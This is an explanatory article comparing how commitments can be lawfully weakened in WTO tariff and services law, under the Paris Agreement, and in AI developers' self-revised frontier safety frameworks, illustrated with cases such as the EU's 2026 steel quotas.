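# Non-backsliding clauses and compensated renegotiation: trade law, climate law and AI safety frameworks

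## How a commitment can be weakened without being broken

Non-backsliding clauses and compensated renegotiation are two ways of dealing with a party that wants to do less than it has promised. A non-backsliding clause forbids the change, while compensated renegotiation allows it if the party offers something of similar value to those who benefited from the promise. Both come mainly from treaties, which can stay in force for decades while governments, prices and technologies change. World trade law has long let countries renegotiate their tariff promises. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, each country writes its own pledge and renews it every five years, and each pledge is expected to go further than the last. Since 2023, AI companies have published commitments about how they will handle dangerous models, and they revise these on their own authority.

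Weakening a commitment means lawfully changing it so that it requires less of the party that made it. The law treats weakening a commitment, breaking it and withdrawing from an agreement very differently, though people confuse the three in everyday speech.

### Breaking, leaving and changing a promise

Suppose a member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) has promised never to charge more than a 10% duty on imported bicycles. Its bicycle makers are losing customers to imports, and the government now wants to charge 30%.

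A country that has promised to keep a duty at or below 10% could start charging 30%. *Understanding import tariffs under WTO law* (Grieger, 2025) explains that a member violates WTO law if it raises a duty above its promised ceiling on its own authority. The 10% promise remains in force, so other governments can bring a case based on it, and a later government can comply again by returning to 10%, without negotiating anything. *The World Trade Organization After Trump* (2026) quotes a warning from the trade economist Richard Baldwin that recent American tariffs violate the ceilings the United States agreed to.

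A breach can also continue after a ruling against it. *Why Countries Retain Membership in International Trade Institutions* (Kerr, 2024) recounts how the European Union lost a WTO case over its ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle, then kept its market closed and accepted retaliation from the countries that had brought the case. Trade lawyers have argued over whether accepting retaliation gives a member the right to keep breaking a rule. Those who say it doesn't hold that a ruling obliges the losing member to change its practice, and that retaliation is only a fallback for when it fails to. On that view, the EU's obligation stayed the same however long it accepted the retaliation.

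The bicycle country could instead leave the WTO by giving six months' written notice, with no reason required. But withdrawal covers the whole body of WTO agreements, so a government that only wanted to raise the price of bicycles would also give up its claim on every promise other members had made to it. Returning is slow, since new members have taken 10.3 years on average to negotiate their entry. Kerr counts four withdrawals from the WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), and none from the WTO up to August 2024. In *Exiting Treaties*, the legal scholar Helfer (2005) argues that scholars had wrongly grouped exit with breach. A state that exits does so publicly and lawfully, and the sanctions and reputational damage it faces differ from those faced by a state that cheats. The exiting state remains answerable for violations it committed before it left.

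A government that has promised to keep a duty at or below 10% but wants to charge 30% can also stay in the agreement and change the promise. Each WTO member lists its promises in a legal document called its schedule. In *Renegotiation of concessions under the procedures of Article XXVIII of the GATT*, a presentation from the WTO Secretariat, Martí explains that members can alter their schedules permanently, upwards as well as downwards, if they negotiate with the members most concerned. Once the ceiling is 30%, nobody can complain of a 30% duty, and a future government has no 10% promise to return to. Weakening a commitment this way is in one respect more serious than breaching it, because it changes the standard by which outsiders can judge the government's conduct, which a breach would leave in place.

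Escape clauses are related, but they let a party suspend a commitment without weakening it. WTO rules on safeguards, for instance, let a member exceed its tariff ceiling in certain circumstances, but the ceiling does not change and applies again when the emergency measure ends.

### Pay, refrain, advance or explain

Rules on weakening differ in what they require of the party that wants to do it. There are four main possibilities.

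Under compensated renegotiation, a party can weaken a commitment if it offers those who benefit from that commitment something of similar value in exchange. The bicycle country might lower its tariff ceiling on motorcycles from 20% to 5%. Bicycle exporters are worse off and motorcycle exporters better off, but the bargain as a whole is meant to stay about as favourable to trade as before.

Three sorts of clause can stop a party from weakening its commitment, and they differ mostly in the baseline they protect. Under a standstill clause, a party may not become more restrictive than it was on a fixed date. Suppose the bicycle country was charging 6% on that date, well under its ceiling, and later cut the duty to 4%. If the clause covers the duty actually charged, the country can go back up to 6% but no further. Under a ratchet clause, any later liberalisation or improvement automatically becomes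 the new minimum, so the cut to 4% is irreversible as soon as the government makes it. Under a non-regression clause, a party may not lower its existing level of protection, for example in environmental or labour law, but the clause often applies only where the lowering affects trade or investment. With that limit, a government could still relax a workplace rule in an industry that neither exports nor competes with imports. Each of the three clauses can put a party in breach for an amendment it would otherwise have been free to make.

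Progression is the expectation that each new version of a commitment goes beyond the one before it. A ratchet, by contrast, holds a party to improvements it has chosen to make but does not require any. A country that keeps a tariff at 6% for thirty years satisfies both a standstill clause and a ratchet, but fails a progression rule at the first renewal. Because progression applies only at renewal, it suits commitments with a fixed term, but it does not by itself govern changes made during a term.

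Some commitments let a party weaken them as much as it likes, provided that it publishes the new version and gives its reasons. Nobody else can veto the change or receives compensation for it. For example, Zhu (2026) reports in *Silent Revision* that a Californian statute requires large AI developers that make a "material modification" to their safety policies to publish the new text with a justification within thirty days. Zhu points out that explaining why a document changed is different from listing what changed. A developer can therefore explain its reasons in full and still leave readers to find the deletions themselves.

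### Tariff bindings, climate pledges and safety frameworks

The bicycle ceiling is a tariff binding, which is a WTO member's promise not to charge more than a stated duty on a product. The stated duty is the bound rate, and the duty the member charges is the applied rate. Trade lawyers use the broader term "concession" for a tariff binding or a similar market-access promise in a member's schedule. Bound and applied rates can differ widely, as the 2024 averages in WTO, ITC and UNCTAD's *World Tariff Profiles 2025* (2025) show.

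| WTO member | Product categories with a bound rate (%) | Average bound rate (%) | Average applied rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 74.3 | 50.8 | 16.2 |
| Mexico | 100 | 36.2 | 7.4 |
| Brazil | 100 | 31.4 | 12.0 |
| China | 100 | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| European Union | 100 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| United States | 100 | 3.4 | 3.3 |

India's two averages are not exactly comparable, because about a quarter of its product categories have no ceiling, but the general pattern is clear. Brazil could more than double its average tariff without breaking or weakening any promise, while the EU has almost no room to raise its own. Economists call the gap between the ceiling and the applied tariff "binding overhang", and the World Bank's *Types of Tariffs* reports their argument that a large gap makes a country's trade policy less predictable. The gap also shows that a country weakens a commitment only by changing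 what it promised. If the country in the bicycle example had bound its duty at 35%, it could have raised the duty to 30% overnight without triggering any rule on weakening.

A nationally determined contribution, or NDC, is the climate pledge that each party to the Paris Agreement writes for itself. Under the earlier Kyoto Protocol, governments negotiated binding emission limits for developed countries. Bodansky (2021), in *Paris Agreement*, separates the treaty's legal requirements from its expectations. A party must prepare and communicate an NDC every five years, account for it, and pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving it, but it has no legal obligation to achieve it. Bodansky counts progression from one NDC to the next among the expectations. A country therefore breaks the treaty if it submits no pledge, but not if it makes a serious attempt at its target and misses. The agreement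 relies on publicity to make up for this, with reports every two years, reviews by experts and other governments, and a collective stocktake every five years. Bodansky notes that the first round of pledges fell short of the agreement's own temperature goals, so much depends on later rounds being stronger.

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which model capabilities are dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do when it finds them. A typical dangerous capability is helping someone with little training to make a biological weapon. The idea came from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and the first such policy appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve that existed by March 2025. Nine set thresholds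 for dangerous capabilities. Eight named conditions for halting plans to release a model, and seven named conditions for halting its development. A provision for updating the policy was the only one of the nine elements METR looked for that appeared in all twelve documents.

AI developers do revise their safety frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4. No other company or government had to agree to any of these frameworks, and each developer can rewrite its own alone. A country cannot rewrite a tariff binding alone, and although it can rewrite its NDC, it does so under a treaty that sets the timetable and the expected direction of change.

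### Why precise promises come under pressure

A vague promise rarely needs amending. If the bicycle country had promised to keep its duties "reasonable", it could charge 30% and argue that 30% was reasonable. Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, lists such self-serving interpretation among the informal ways in which states loosen their treaties. A numerical ceiling leaves no room for it. As long as the applied rate is comfortably below the ceiling, the promise doesn't constrain the government and may go unnoticed for years. Once the government wants to exceed the ceiling, it has to comply anyway, break the promise openly, leave the agreement, or get the promise changed. Parties are therefore likely to ask to amend a precise commitment just when it starts to constrain them.

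Helfer argues that agreements still need an amendment procedure, because negotiators cannot foresee everything, some agreements turn out to require more than states can bear, and without a lawful way to adjust them the likely result is widespread violation. But if the procedure is too easy, parties will use it whenever compliance is inconvenient, and their partners, expecting this, will put less effort into complying themselves. Honest and opportunistic requests are hard to tell apart from outside. A party may have learned that it set the number badly, or it may dislike being held to a number that was fine.

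AI developers face the same choice when they write their thresholds. OpenAI's framework, as METR quoted it in March 2025, allowed the company to deploy only models that scored "medium" or lower for risk after safeguards. If a new model scores "high", a company with such a rule must find better safeguards, hold the model back, break the rule or rewrite it. Microsoft said it chose qualitative thresholds because they offer flexibility while understanding of the risks is still developing. That is a fair reason, but Microsoft will also seldom need to amend such thresholds, partly because it is hard to say when a model has crossed one.

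### What to ask of any device

Who is owed a commitment matters most for compensated renegotiation, which requires someone to compensate. A WTO member owes a tariff binding to the other members, and import statistics show which of them sell it the most bicycles and so stand to lose most. A country owes its NDC to all the other parties to the treaty, though none of them bargained for that particular pledge. A safety framework has no counterparty. It protects the public, who gave nothing in return for it and have no representative present when the developer revises it.

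A weakened tariff commitment is easy to recognize, because anyone can see that 30 is more than 10. Even so, some changes to tariff commitments are only clerical, as when members rewrite their schedules to match new international product codes and leave every rate the same. It is therefore useful to ask whether a change is material, meaning that it alters what a commitment requires and not only its wording. Zhu counts a change to a safety framework as material if it alters a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the developer will disclose, or what consequence follows. Applying such a test takes close reading of two long documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) adds that outsiders have difficulty telling adaptation from weakening when a developer publishes no log of its changes.

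The consequences of weakening a commitment differ across the three fields. A WTO member that raises a tariff ceiling owes compensation or faces retaliation. The Paris Agreement has a compliance committee, which Bodansky describes as facilitative and non-adversarial, so a government that submits a weak new pledge mainly risks embarrassment. For AI safety frameworks, Zhu identifies two jurisdictions that attach legal duties to revision. California requires developers to publish a justification for the change, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers that sign it to send each update to the EU's AI Office. A developer can meet both duties, as Zhu describes them, and still keep the weaker text.

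## What a country owes when it withdraws a tariff promise

A government that wants to raise its ceiling on bicycle duties from 10% to 30% has to use the procedure in Article XXVIII of the GATT, because Article II makes the rates in a member's schedule binding (GATT, *The Text of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, 1986). The original 1947 agreement fixed these schedules until the start of 1951. Governments extended that date in stages to 1958 and considered requests for changes case by case in the meantime. They rewrote Article XXVIII in 1954–55. During the negotiations that created the WTO, they added an Understanding that settles some of the details.

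The WTO's *Article XXVIII Modification of Schedules*, a guide to the article's drafting and use, records that supporters of the provision in 1947 wanted governments to be able to withdraw single items instead of leaving the whole agreement.

### Three ways to open a renegotiation

By default, tariff promises hold for three years at a time. Under paragraph 1 of the article, a member may change or withdraw any of them on the first day of each three-year period, counting from 1 January 1958. Martí gives the current period as 2024 to 2026, so the next such day is 1 January 2027. To use it, a member had to give notice between July and September 2026 and must finish negotiating by the end of December. The following opening under paragraph 1 is in 2030.

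Under paragraph 4 of GATT Article XXVIII, a government that cannot wait may ask to renegotiate at any time. The other members have thirty days to decide and may authorise the renegotiation in "special circumstances". The country then has sixty days to reach agreement, or longer if many products are involved. If the talks fail, it can refer the matter to the whole membership, which gives its views and tries to bring about a settlement. Without a settlement, the country may still change or withdraw its tariff promise, unless the members find that it has "unreasonably failed to offer adequate compensation".

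The other members can collectively stop a change only on this route, by refusing authorisation at the start or by making that finding at the end. The treaty's notes still favour the applicant in some cases. Members must normally authorise a request from a country that depends on a few primary commodities and needs tariffs for revenue or to diversify its economy. When judging an offer, they must make allowance for a country that has already bound most of its tariffs at very low rates, since it has few concessions left to offer.

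Members mostly use the third route, in paragraph 5. Before a three-year period begins, a member can notify the others that it reserves the right to change its schedule during that period. It can then open negotiations at any time during the period, with no deadline for finishing them. In exchange, the other members gain the same freedom over any promises they initially negotiated with it. In *Tariff Negotiations and Renegotiations under the GATT and the WTO*, a study based mainly on the WTO's archives, Hoda (2001) finds that the three routes have essentially the same substantive requirements and differ mainly in their time limits. The three-year lock is weaker than it looks, because a government can reserve its rights before every period without asking permission or naming a product.

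### Who negotiates and who is only consulted

Suppose five countries sell bicycles to the country that wants to raise its ceiling.

| Exporter | Share of bicycle imports | Position | Right before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Largest supplier | Negotiation |
| B | 20% | Bargained for the 10% ceiling decades ago | Negotiation |
| C | 14% | None of the special positions | Consultation |
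| D | 9% | None of the special positions | None |
| E | 7% | These sales are 30% of its total exports | Negotiation |

B holds what trade lawyers call initial negotiating rights, because it struck the original bargain. A has a principal supplying interest, because it now sells more bicycles in this market than B does. The drafters added this second category so that a country with a larger stake than the original negotiator could protect that stake. To keep the talks manageable, the notes provide for only one principal supplier, or two where their shares are nearly equal.

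C has a "substantial interest", a term that the treaty's notes describe as incapable of precise definition. In practice, members have recognised any country with at least 10% of the imports, so D, at 9%, falls just short. E's market share would not give it standing either, but under the WTO's *Understanding on the Interpretation of Article XXVIII*, the member whose total exports depend most heavily on sales of the product in that market also counts as a principal supplier. Governments added this rule in 1994 to spread negotiating rights to small and medium-sized exporters.

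Initial negotiating rights are harder to trace than they appear in the table. In the early rounds of GATT talks, governments bargained product by product, so it was clear which country had obtained each concession. From the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, the main trading countries cut tariffs by a general formula, so most concessions were not negotiated with any one country. Governments therefore decided to give the right to whichever country was the principal supplier when a country wanted to change the concession. According to Hoda, they made no such decision for the concessions agreed in the Uruguay Round, which ended in 1994.

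The applicant starts the process by notifying the WTO of the products concerned and supplying three years of import statistics. Exporting countries then have ninety days to claim an interest. The claim stands if the applicant accepts it. Otherwise, the exporting country can take it to the relevant WTO council. Only trade at the ordinary tariff, the one open to all members, counts towards a claim, so a country generally can't base one on bicycles it ships duty-free under a regional trade deal.

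The limit on which countries can join the negotiations was deliberate, although it disadvantages countries like D. At the 1947 talks, one speaker warned that countries wanting to be difficult could delay a change by claiming an interest that was "exceedingly remote".

Under paragraph 2, the negotiating countries "shall endeavour" to keep concessions in general as favourable to trade as before. The country withdrawing its promise usually does this by lowering its ceilings on other products, such as the bicycle country's ceiling on motorcycles, and the lower rate then applies to imports from every WTO member. A will therefore ask for cuts on products that it sells more successfully than its rivals do. Under the Understanding, a principal supplier also gets initial negotiating rights over the new concession, unless the two sides agree on another form of compensation. If the bicycle country later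 wants to restore its old motorcycle ceiling, it will have to negotiate with A again.

### Going ahead without agreement

If the talks fail, paragraph 3 still allows the applicant to make the change. Countries A, B, C and E then have six months to withdraw "substantially equivalent concessions" that they had initially negotiated with the bicycle country, after giving thirty days' written notice. They do not need permission. The subcommittee that drafted the article in 1947 thought this was fair because the applicant could also act without approval.

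C had only a right to be consulted, but it can retaliate on the same terms as the others, even if A, B and E have accepted the applicant's offer and only C is dissatisfied. The difference between negotiating and being consulted matters only during the negotiations.

Hoda calls the right to modify or withdraw a concession "absolute", provided that the country follows the procedure. The duty to compensate therefore does not give A a veto. If A refuses every offer, the bicycle country can still raise its 10% ceiling, and the most A can do is take back promises of about the same value. The treaty's notes state that an applicant should not have to provide compensation, or suffer retaliation, greater than the change it is making. So the bicycle country can decide in advance whether a 30% ceiling is worth the likely compensation or retaliation, and A gains nothing by holding out for more than its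 loss.

When Kazakhstan joined the WTO, it accepted something much closer to a veto by other members over increases in its tariff ceilings. It belongs to the Eurasian Economic Union, a customs union whose common tariff is in places higher than the ceilings Kazakhstan promised WTO members. Martí explains that Kazakhstan may raise those ceilings only after reaching agreement with every affected member, and that if they cannot agree, the matter goes to the General Council. Under the ordinary rules of Article XXVIII, a single dissatisfied exporter could not hold up the change in this way.

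The 1947 negotiators wanted retaliation to restore the balance, not to punish. One called it "a negotiation in reverse". They agreed that retaliation must respect the most-favoured-nation rule, under which a WTO member has to give all other members the best treatment it gives to any of them. If A withdraws its low ceiling on wine because the bicycle country exports wine, every other wine exporter loses the benefit of that ceiling too.

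Retaliating is therefore awkward and can be expensive. A's own consumers may pay more for wine, and wine exporters that had nothing to do with bicycles lose their protection. The drafters did not want to deal with consequences beyond the first change and the response to it. But in a 1990 dispute between Canada and the European Communities (EC), the EU's predecessor in trade matters, an arbitrator held that a retaliating country must compensate third countries with negotiating rights over the products it chooses. A would do best to pick goods that come almost entirely from the bicycle country. If there are none, its threat is less credible, and the bicycle country may be able to offer less.

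### How much trade to compensate for

The treaty gives a method for calculating compensation only when a country replaces an unlimited tariff concession with a tariff-rate quota, which admits a set volume of imports at a low or zero duty and applies a higher duty to everything above it. Suppose the bicycle country keeps its 10% duty for the first 80,000 bicycles a year and charges 30% on the rest. It imported 90,000, 100,000 and 110,000 bicycles in the last three years.

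Under paragraph 6 of the Understanding, the country must first estimate "future trade prospects", meaning what imports would have been without the quota. It does this in two ways and takes the larger result:

- It averages the three years, which gives 100,000. It then adds either the average annual growth rate over the period or 10%, whichever is greater. Imports grew by 11.1% and then by 10%, an average of about 10.6%, so the result is about 110,600.
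- It takes the latest year, 110,000, and adds 10%, which gives 121,000.

The larger figure is 121,000. Subtracting the quota of 80,000 leaves 41,000 bicycles a year on which the country owes compensation. At the latest year's import level, only 30,000 bicycles would face the higher duty. The difference is intentional, because the Understanding provides that compensation should exceed the trade actually affected. This gives exporters some credit for growth they would probably have had.

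The formula is generous to exporters even when imports are falling. If imports had fallen from 110,000 to 100,000 to 90,000 over the three years, the average would still be 100,000, and the 10% minimum would raise it to 110,000. The second method would give only 99,000, so the higher figure would apply. The country would owe compensation on 30,000 bicycles, although its quota of 80,000 was only 10,000 below the latest year's imports.

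A country can also avoid compensation under this formula by setting a large enough quota, which would be 121,000 in the first example. The EU defended its poultry quotas on this ground when China challenged them at the WTO. The dispute panel's report, *European Union* (2017), accepts that a country which follows the formula has normally met its duty to keep concessions as favourable as before.

The Understanding also caps compensation at what the country would owe for withdrawing the concession completely. Without this cap, a country that kept a tiny quota could owe more than one that withdrew the whole concession. If negotiators valued complete withdrawal at the latest year's imports of 110,000 bicycles, a quota of 5,000 would produce 116,000 under the formula, and the cap would reduce this to 110,000. But the Understanding has no rule for valuing complete withdrawal, so countries could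 dispute the cap too.

The answer also depends on which years count as the most recent, because imports can change a good deal during a renegotiation that lasts for years. China argued that the EU should have used the three years before the talks ended, when Chinese poultry exports to the EU were rising. The WTO panel disagreed and held that a country may use figures from before the talks began. It reasoned that a benchmark that moved every year could prolong negotiations indefinitely and would tempt whichever side expected better figures to stall.

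The formula gives a number of bicycles. Someone still has to decide, without a formula, how large a cut in the motorcycle tariff would make up for 41,000 bicycles a year.

### Why nobody knows the exact price

In 1988 the GATT's legal adviser said that negotiators usually valued a concession by looking at imports over the previous three years, including the trend, the size of the proposed tariff increase, and how strongly buyers were likely to react to higher prices. Governments had twice agreed that they could not draw up firm rules, and left the calculation to the negotiators in each case.

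The estimate of lost sales can vary severalfold depending on how strongly buyers respond to price. Suppose the bicycle country imports $110 million worth of bicycles a year and raises the duty on all of them from 10% to 30%. If sellers pass on the whole increase, the price to buyers rises by about 18%. If each 1% rise in price reduces imports by 1%, exporters lose about $20 million in sales. If it reduces them by 3%, they lose about $60 million. A will presumably argue for the higher estimate and the bicycle country for the lower one, and they will then swap positions when they discuss motorcycles.

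In 1978, a GATT panel ruled on Canada's retaliation against the EC, which had replaced a fixed charge on zinc with a percentage duty that the panel considered too high. The panel decided that Canada was entitled to retaliate but had gone too far by withdrawing concessions equivalent to all its zinc exports to the EC rather than to the damage done. It declined to say what the right amount would have been, citing the complexity of valuing a tariff binding. If a panel with both sides' evidence would not name a figure, two governments with opposite interests are unlikely to find one by calculation.

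Past deals offer less guidance than they might, because the treaty's notes call for negotiations to take place with "the greatest possible secrecy". The secrecy is meant to keep traders from learning of tariff changes early, but it also makes it hard to build a record of what countries gave up in earlier deals. In the poultry case, the WTO panel asked whether negotiators had ever updated their list of interested exporters partway through a renegotiation. China and the other governments that answered could not cite an instance.

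In the same case, the EU and China agreed that any WTO member may challenge compensation as inadequate, including one that took no part in the talks. This may be the only recourse for D, which has 9% of the bicycle market. D cannot demand a negotiation or withdraw its own concessions under Article XXVIII, and the lower motorcycle tariff will help it only if it makes motorcycles.

The rules on standing also tend to preserve old market shares. China had sold little poultry in the EU during the years the EU used as its reference, partly because EU food-safety rules restricted imports from China. China asked to be recognized based on what it would have sold without those restrictions. The treaty's notes allow for such lost trade, but only if a "discriminatory" restriction on quantities caused it. The panel found that China had not shown this, so the EU could leave China out of the negotiations.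 The EU later agreed to open quotas for Chinese poultry to comply with the ruling, according to the European Parliament, but only after years of litigation.

Even perfectly calculated compensation would benefit foreign motorcycle makers, not the foreign bicycle makers who lose sales. In the country that raises its bicycle tariff, the bicycle industry gains protection while the motorcycle industry faces more competition. If the talks fail and A retaliates against wine, the harm falls on that country's winegrowers instead. Article XXVIII balances concessions between countries and leaves each government to deal with the winners and losers at home.

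Compensation is a weaker restraint on the industry that asks for protection, because that industry bears none of the burden directly. Any restraint has to come from other industries, such as motorcycle makers and winegrowers, which have good reason to object but are less likely to find out in time because the talks are secret.

### Arbitration before the change in services

The WTO's General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) has its own renegotiation procedure in Article XXI. A typical GATS commitment is a promise to let foreign banks open branches. Such promises are even harder to value than tariff bindings because there is no duty rate to compare and customs officers do not record the trade.

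A member may change or withdraw a services commitment once it has been in force for three years, with at least three months' notice. Any member whose benefits may suffer can ask for negotiations and need not show a particular market share. As with tariffs, the aim is to keep the overall level of commitments as favourable to trade as before. If the members cannot agree, an affected member may take the question of compensation to arbitration.

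Under the wording reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of Modification of Schedules Clause in Contracts*, the country may not make its change until it has provided compensation in line with the arbitrators' findings. If it goes ahead without complying, the members that took part in the arbitration may withdraw substantially equivalent benefits, in an amount determined by the findings. They may withdraw these benefits from the offending country alone, which avoids the problems with third countries that make tariff retaliation awkward.

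A government can still change a services commitment and accept the consequences, so affected members have no absolute veto there either. But it would be violating an express prohibition, and independent arbitrators would already have decided what it owed. Under Article XXVIII, by contrast, the country that withdraws a tariff promise and the countries that retaliate each start with their own estimate of what is owed.

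The protection depends on an affected member requesting arbitration. Law Insider also reproduces an EC letter about a set of changes to its services commitments. No affected member had requested arbitration before the deadline, so the EC was free to proceed under Article XXI.

India and Australia went to arbitration over a change that Australia proposed, but they disagreed about what the arbitrators were supposed to decide. In *Australia's Written Submission*, published by its Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, Australia argued that the arbitrators' task was to examine compensation, that only benefits under its own services schedule counted, and that India had not claimed any relevant loss. On that view, a government that objects to a change but loses no trade from it has nothing to gain from arbitration.

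## How compensated renegotiation has worked in practice

Since the WTO opened in 1995, its members have begun or completed 58 renegotiations of their tariff promises. The WTO's *Factual Report on the Status of Renegotiations Under Article XXVIII* (2026) lists each one, with the products involved and the number of members that claimed an interest. For an organisation with 166 members, fewer than two a year is not many. Counting from the list gives these outcomes:

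| Position in February 2026 | Renegotiations |
|---|---|
| WTO has certified the new schedule | 26 |
| Talks concluded, schedule not yet certified | 5 |
| Still open | 16 |
| Member withdrew its request | 6 |
| Lapsed when the member joined the EU | 3 |
| Other members refused permission | 1 |
| Unclear | 1 |

Certification is the last formal step, in which the WTO's director-general confirms the new text of the schedule. One of the six withdrawals was a technicality, because Grenada replaced its request with a nearly identical one that succeeded. The only request refused was Trinidad and Tobago's, made in 2018, to renegotiate its duty on one type of cement. The WTO's online database, *Article XXVIII*, has slightly lower totals of 53 procedures and 22 certifications.

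Successful requests have mostly been narrow. El Salvador, Honduras and Grenada renegotiated their commitments on chicken, Chile and Moldova renegotiated theirs on sugar, and the EU renegotiated commitments on products including garlic, rice, butter and bananas. Few exporting members claimed an interest in the smaller markets. None did for chicken meat in El Salvador, and only one did in Honduras. Broad requests tend to stay open. In 2023, eight West African countries each notified a request covering between 137 and 1,130 product lines, and these requests make up half of the open cases.

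The WTO's list gives the year each request began but not the year it ended. Certification letters are numbered in sequence, though, which gives a minimum duration for some requests. The letter for a 1993 request by Senegal has a higher number than the letter for a Swiss request from 2018, so Senegal's took at least 25 years. By the same reasoning, a 1995 Swiss request on wine took at least 18 years. The oldest open case dates from 2005 and concerns the Netherlands Antilles, a Caribbean territory dissolved in 2010.

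These delays hurt the applicant less than they seem to, because a member can apply its new duty or quota long before the WTO certifies the change, as the EU has done with steel.

### The EU's steel quotas

The EU's safeguard on steel let in fixed volumes duty-free and charged 25% on anything above them. It was due to expire on 30 June 2026 because WTO rules limit safeguards to eight years. In October 2025 the European Commission proposed a replacement with no expiry date. The EU notified the WTO that it would renegotiate 303 product lines, and by February 2026 eight members had claimed an interest.

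The new measure took effect on 1 July 2026. It cut the duty-free volume by 47%, to 18.3 million tonnes a year, and doubled the duty on imports above that volume to 50%. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Addressing the negative trade-related effects of global overcapacity* (2026), legislators calculated the volume by applying imports' 2013 share of the EU market, about 13%, to the EU's steel consumption in 2024. The 2013 share predates the worst of the world's excess steel capacity.

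Because the WTO's compensation formula starts from recent imports, a quota based on 2013 can leave a large gap to compensate for. The old duty-free quotas totalled 33.8 million tonnes. If recent imports were close to that, the gap would be more than 15 million tonnes a year, even with no allowance for growth.

The EU has mainly offered its partners better shares of the steel quota itself, rather than lower duties on other products. The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on Implementing the EU's Steel Regulation* describes talks with more than twenty partners, most of which have free trade agreements with the EU. The EU reserved half of the total quota for partners with such agreements and opened the other half to everyone. A partner that loses 20% of its quota when the average loss is 47% has done well in the talks, but it still has less access than before.

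The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1457* (2026) shows how much a free trade agreement was worth. For hot-rolled sheet, which makes up nearly a third of the total, India receives 299,000 tonnes from the open half of the quota and Taiwan a similar 279,000. India receives another 298,000 tonnes from the reserved half because the EU counts it as a present or future free trade partner, while Taiwan receives none.

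South Korea did better than most. Its own quota fell by 19.7%, from 2.58 to 2.07 million tonnes, but it can also compete for volumes shared among free trade partners (Lee, 2026, *Korea secures 2.07 mil. ton dedicated EU steel quota under new TRQ*). Its president had raised steel with EU leaders at a summit three weeks before the measure began, and its trade minister argued that Korean steel supplies Korean-built car and battery plants in Europe. Such appeals are not part of the WTO's formula, but they probably helped South Korea more than three years of import statistics alone would have.

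Türkiye, which has a customs union with the EU, did worse on its main product, hot-rolled coil. Its quota fell by 60%, from 1.59 million tonnes to about 642,000, according to EUROMETAL's *EU unveils tighter steel import quotas, new allocation structure*. SteelOrbis reported that the head of a Turkish producers' association complained before the measure began that even the EU's improved offers were below Türkiye's 14.2% share of imports.

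The Commission says that a "significant number" of partners have provisionally agreed to their quotas, without naming them. The rest have until about the end of December 2026 to retaliate. So far the reported responses have been warnings. India's trade minister said in October that other countries could respond with their own restrictions, according to EconoTimes' *India’s Goyal Warns EU Steel Rules Could Spur Trade Retaliation* (2026), and Turkish industry representatives have called for countermeasures.

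At the end of November, Tanatar (2026) reported in *Asian, North African exporters seek EU TRQ adjustments* that Japan and South Korea had asked for larger quotas on flat steel. European steelmakers plan to oppose these requests. The talks are at an early stage, and it is unclear whether any increase would add to the total quota or come out of other countries' shares. Algeria and Tunisia want access outside the quota system, but traders think they are unlikely to get it.

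The exporters have some leverage for now, because the regulation that divides the quota between countries also expires on 31 December. The Commission must put the division to the EU's member states again before then. After 31 December the right to retaliate will lapse unless the EU extends it, but the measures themselves will apply indefinitely, according to the Swiss government's SECO factsheet, *New EU steel measures in force since 1 July 2026*.

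Steel users in the EU, such as carmakers and builders, also bear part of the cost of a change made for another industry. Hot-rolled coil in north-west Europe cost €790 a tonne on 20 November, €100 more than at the start of July. Tanatar attributes the rise partly to the quotas and partly to the EU's new carbon charge on imports.

### Is this what the procedure is for?

Several governments object to the procedure the EU used as well as to the size of the cut. Kanth (2026) reports in *WTO* that in May 2026, China, Brazil, Colombia, Indonesia, Thailand and Türkiye pressed for technical discussions on possible misuse of Article XXVIII. The EU and the United States replied that using the article is a treaty right. At the WTO's safeguards committee in October, Japan said that the EU seemed to want to keep restrictions equivalent to the expired safeguard. The EU answered that the new measure was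 not a safeguard (WTO, 2026).

Before imposing a safeguard, a government must investigate and find that rising imports are causing or threatening serious injury to its industry, and it must eventually lift the measure. Article XXVIII requires neither an injury finding nor an end date. If a government can move to Article XXVIII whenever a safeguard runs out, the time limit on safeguards constrains it much less than it appears to.

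I think most readers of the article would have to concede that the EU has the better legal argument, since the text requires no particular reason.

It does call for compensation, so the stronger complaint is that shares of a smaller quota may not be enough. The United Kingdom made a similar change on the same day, with a 60% cut and the same 50% duty, and Japan and South Korea have raised concerns about that too.

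### Ukraine's 371 products

In 2012 Ukraine notified the WTO that it wanted to renegotiate 371 product lines. Thirty members claimed an interest, the most for any request on the WTO's list. Ukraine withdrew the request at the WTO General Council meeting on 21 October 2014.

The number of products does not explain the reaction to Ukraine's request. Armenia's 2014 request covers 7,036 tariff lines and drew seven claims, and Gabon's covered 4,785 and drew five. But both countries have smaller markets than Ukraine, and both were adjusting their tariffs to those of a customs union, which Ukraine was not. Ukraine had also joined the WTO only in 2008, so it was asking members to reopen terms they had settled four years earlier.

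With thirty claimants, Ukraine would have needed to find tariff cuts that satisfied exporters of very different goods, or face retaliation from many of them at once. That may well have been enough to make it withdraw the request. But a revolution in February 2014 also removed the government that had made the request, and in June the new leadership signed an agreement committing Ukraine to freer trade with the EU. The WTO's list gives no reason for the withdrawal, and the dates fit either explanation. Ukraine's case is therefore weaker evidence that having to compensate deters governments from renegotiating than the thirty claims suggest.

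### Dividing quotas after Brexit

When the United Kingdom left the EU, they had to divide the tariff-rate quotas that the EU had promised on behalf of all its members. They proposed splitting each quota roughly according to where the goods had gone in the past, leaving the total unchanged.

Exporters objected that two smaller quotas are worth less than one large one. Suppose a country could sell 1,000 tonnes of lamb anywhere in the EU at a lower duty, and the split gives it 600 tonnes for the EU and 400 for Britain. If buyers in Britain and the EU each want 500 tonnes one year, the exporter pays the higher duty on 100 tonnes in Britain while 100 tonnes of its EU quota go unused. Under the old quota, it would have paid nothing extra.

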